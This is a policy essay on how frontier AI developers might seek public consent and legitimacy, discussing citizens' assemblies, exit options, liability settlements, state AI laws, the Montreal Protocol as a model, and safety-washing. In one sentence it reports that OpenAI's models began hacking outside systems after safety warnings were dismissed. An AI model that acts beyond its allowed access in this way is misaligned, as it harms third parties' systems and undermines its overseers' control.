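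The argument depends on both governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning the race. If either would rather win, a trusted witness would only confirm that it was still racing. Austin quotes an official at the US Federal Trade Commission who described the administration's view as "We need to win this SI race absolutely". Governments that talk like this might change their minds if they believed that a rival would stop, but an assembly cannot make them.

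A worldwide assembly is at least practical. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change before the Glasgow summit. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 40 Americans and 350 people from India and China combined. Some members would come from countries where disagreeing with the government is dangerous, so the assembly would need to hold secret ballots and protect its members.

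When people are consulted, what is done with their recommendations matters more than who takes part. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 people chosen to reflect the population and a judge as chair, recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. The government held a referendum in May 2018, and 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

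A developer could make an assembly meaningful without waiting for governments by announcing beforehand that it will not begin a specific project if the members refuse. If the members could not stop the project, they would only be advising on how to proceed with it. Lovely suggests asking whether companies should allow recursive self-improvement. The companies may not like the answer, since 63% of Americans in a poll that Austin cites favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

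### Free use, and whether people can still leave

People chose GPS freely while they could still navigate without it, but its spread into phone networks and aviation rules later removed much of that choice. Free AI services are going the same way. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the American government launched America.gov, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as an AI-powered front door to federal services. OpenAI announced a personal assistant the same day. As long as government offices and telephone lines stay open, people who use America.gov have chosen it. If they close, the number of users will mostly reflect how many people need government services.

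A country that can stop using an AI system can press its developer to change it, as Italy did in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The block did Italy little harm because ChatGPT was four months old and little depended on it. A similar order against a system that runs hospital records or tax offices would harm Italians before it harmed the supplier.

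An honest provider makes it easy to leave by letting customers take their data to a rival and by not pressing schools or ministries to shut down the older way of doing things. Models that anyone can download give users more protection, because the supplier cannot cut them off, but nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. A dishonest provider could give a service away until people cannot manage without it and then present their dependence as support. One check is to ask what would happen if a school or hospital switched the system off for a month.

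### Payment, and what people knew when they signed

The Marshall Islands' settlement covered claims "past, present and future" while the United States still held secret records of the fallout. Anthropic's largest known settlement avoided that mistake. Authors had sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books, and in September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a payment of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. Authors could look up their titles on a list, and those who objected could leave the settlement and sue. The settlement released only claims about past conduct, not claims about what the models produce.

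Ordinary terms of service come closer to the Marshallese release. As of December 2024, OpenAI's terms for American users limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Software companies have used such limits for decades, and courts do not always enforce them. But people accept them when they open an account, before they or the company can know what later models will do.

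Payment also cannot cover the largest risks. Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026 valued it at about $1.75 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Dividing the whole of both companies among 8.2 billion people would give:

$3.15 trillion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ $380 each

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth over $130,000 per person. The two companies would not come close to paying that even if they handed over everything they own. Many poor people would still accept $380 because they need it, so offering cash in return for giving up future claims would be especially open to abuse.

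It is better for developers to share their gains unconditionally than in exchange for consent. In 2020 researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which a developer would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the company, although most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A developer could do either without conditions, so that recipients could take the money and still oppose the project.

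A settlement for past harm is honest if the victims have the facts and can refuse. Nobody has the facts about unknown future harm, so the developer should offer to accept liability for it and should not ask people to waive their claims. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Such lawsuits will show how far existing liability law reaches.

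### Law, and whether control moves in time

Washington gave up its authority over the domain name root 16 years after its first deadline. AI may not allow that much time.

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

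These laws solve part of the problem with promises. In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic therefore broke no law when it dropped its pledge to pause, even though the law was already in force. ARI argues that developers have backslid on their commitments over the past year, and that government should set mandatory standards because those who gain from weak rules should not write them.

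None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. New York came closest. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text, negotiated with the governor, omits the ban.

Elected legislators made these laws, so they have a better claim to speak for the public than any company or assembly. But they represent only the three states' roughly 72 million people, less than 1% of the world's population. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's decisions on how to apply its law to affect AI governance in other countries too. If so, people there will get some protection without having had a vote.

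Congress could replace the state laws. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that it described how state law would be overridden in far more detail than the methods of measurement, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress passed it in that form, the law would remove working rules before anyone had built their replacements. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly passengers in them. The comparison only partly fits, because a dangerous model, unlike a grounded aircraft, could cause damage while its developer was still testing it.

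Amodei has suggested joint governance by democracies, which would be the largest transfer of control that any developer has discussed, but he expects it to take years. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, governments would take over after the company had made its most important decision.

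Choosing which governments to involve is also difficult. Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI in September. But the companies designed their standards authority in private, and Görgen complains that most of the world was absent from the decisions that month. A group limited to the G7 countries would represent about a tenth of humanity.

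An honest transfer of control would start with a body that has the power to refuse, and the developer would take no irreversible step until that body approved it. For example, a company could agree not to let its models improve themselves without close human control until such a body existed and had approved it. A company could abuse this process by promising to share control later, on terms it sets and with governments it selects.

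### Would a demand for consent amount to a ban?

Defenders of the developers can object that these tests are too strict, because the world will never agree on anything this important. If consent means the approval of every person, they are right. Even if it meant only the approval of every government, and each of the 193 members of the UN had an independent 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them would agree is:

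0.99^193 ≈ 14%

Governments can also agree in advance to be bound by decisions they vote against. Every UN member state has done so by joining the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds of them vote in favor, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. In practice they have always reached consensus, perhaps because everyone knows that a vote is possible.

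A rule like this would not cover countries that stayed out. Governments took years to build trust in the ozone treaty, and they started with a problem that scientists could measure. An AI agreement would probably begin with a few states and a narrow question, such as whether to permit recursive self-improvement. Everyday uses of existing models would need no global vote, so requiring consent would not ban AI.

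Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die if it arrived a year later. If that year of delay cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8.2 million lives on average. These effects are invented, but the example shows that reasonable people can disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much a year of safety work would achieve. That disagreement is a reason to ask more people than just the developers, who have billions of dollars at stake in one of the answers.

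### Would these steps make reckless projects respectable?

Critics of the developers worry that a company with a framework, an auditor and a citizens' panel looks responsible, and so may find it easier to raise money and avoid regulation while taking the same risks as before.

The Accord gives them some evidence. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. 李 cites a person who worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and who thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

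But a boycott of partial measures would leave outsiders knowing less. Without access to Anthropic, METR could not have contradicted the company's risk report, and without a published policy, nobody could have noticed that Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause. The company would have avoided both problems by taking neither measure.

Reviewers and participants can limit the damage by making their terms public before they start. An auditor can state that it checked whether certain controls worked and did not judge whether the company should build the model. Members of an assembly can insist that nobody describe their advice as approval. They can also resign publicly if a company misuses their names, unless they have signed an agreement that forbids it.

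The companies' board committees are due to review compliance with the Accord by the end of January 2027, and each company will then have to decide how much to publish. A summary in which every control works would be hard to interpret, because it could result from either good controls or a lenient auditor. A report that led a company to delay a profitable model would be much better evidence that the review had some power.
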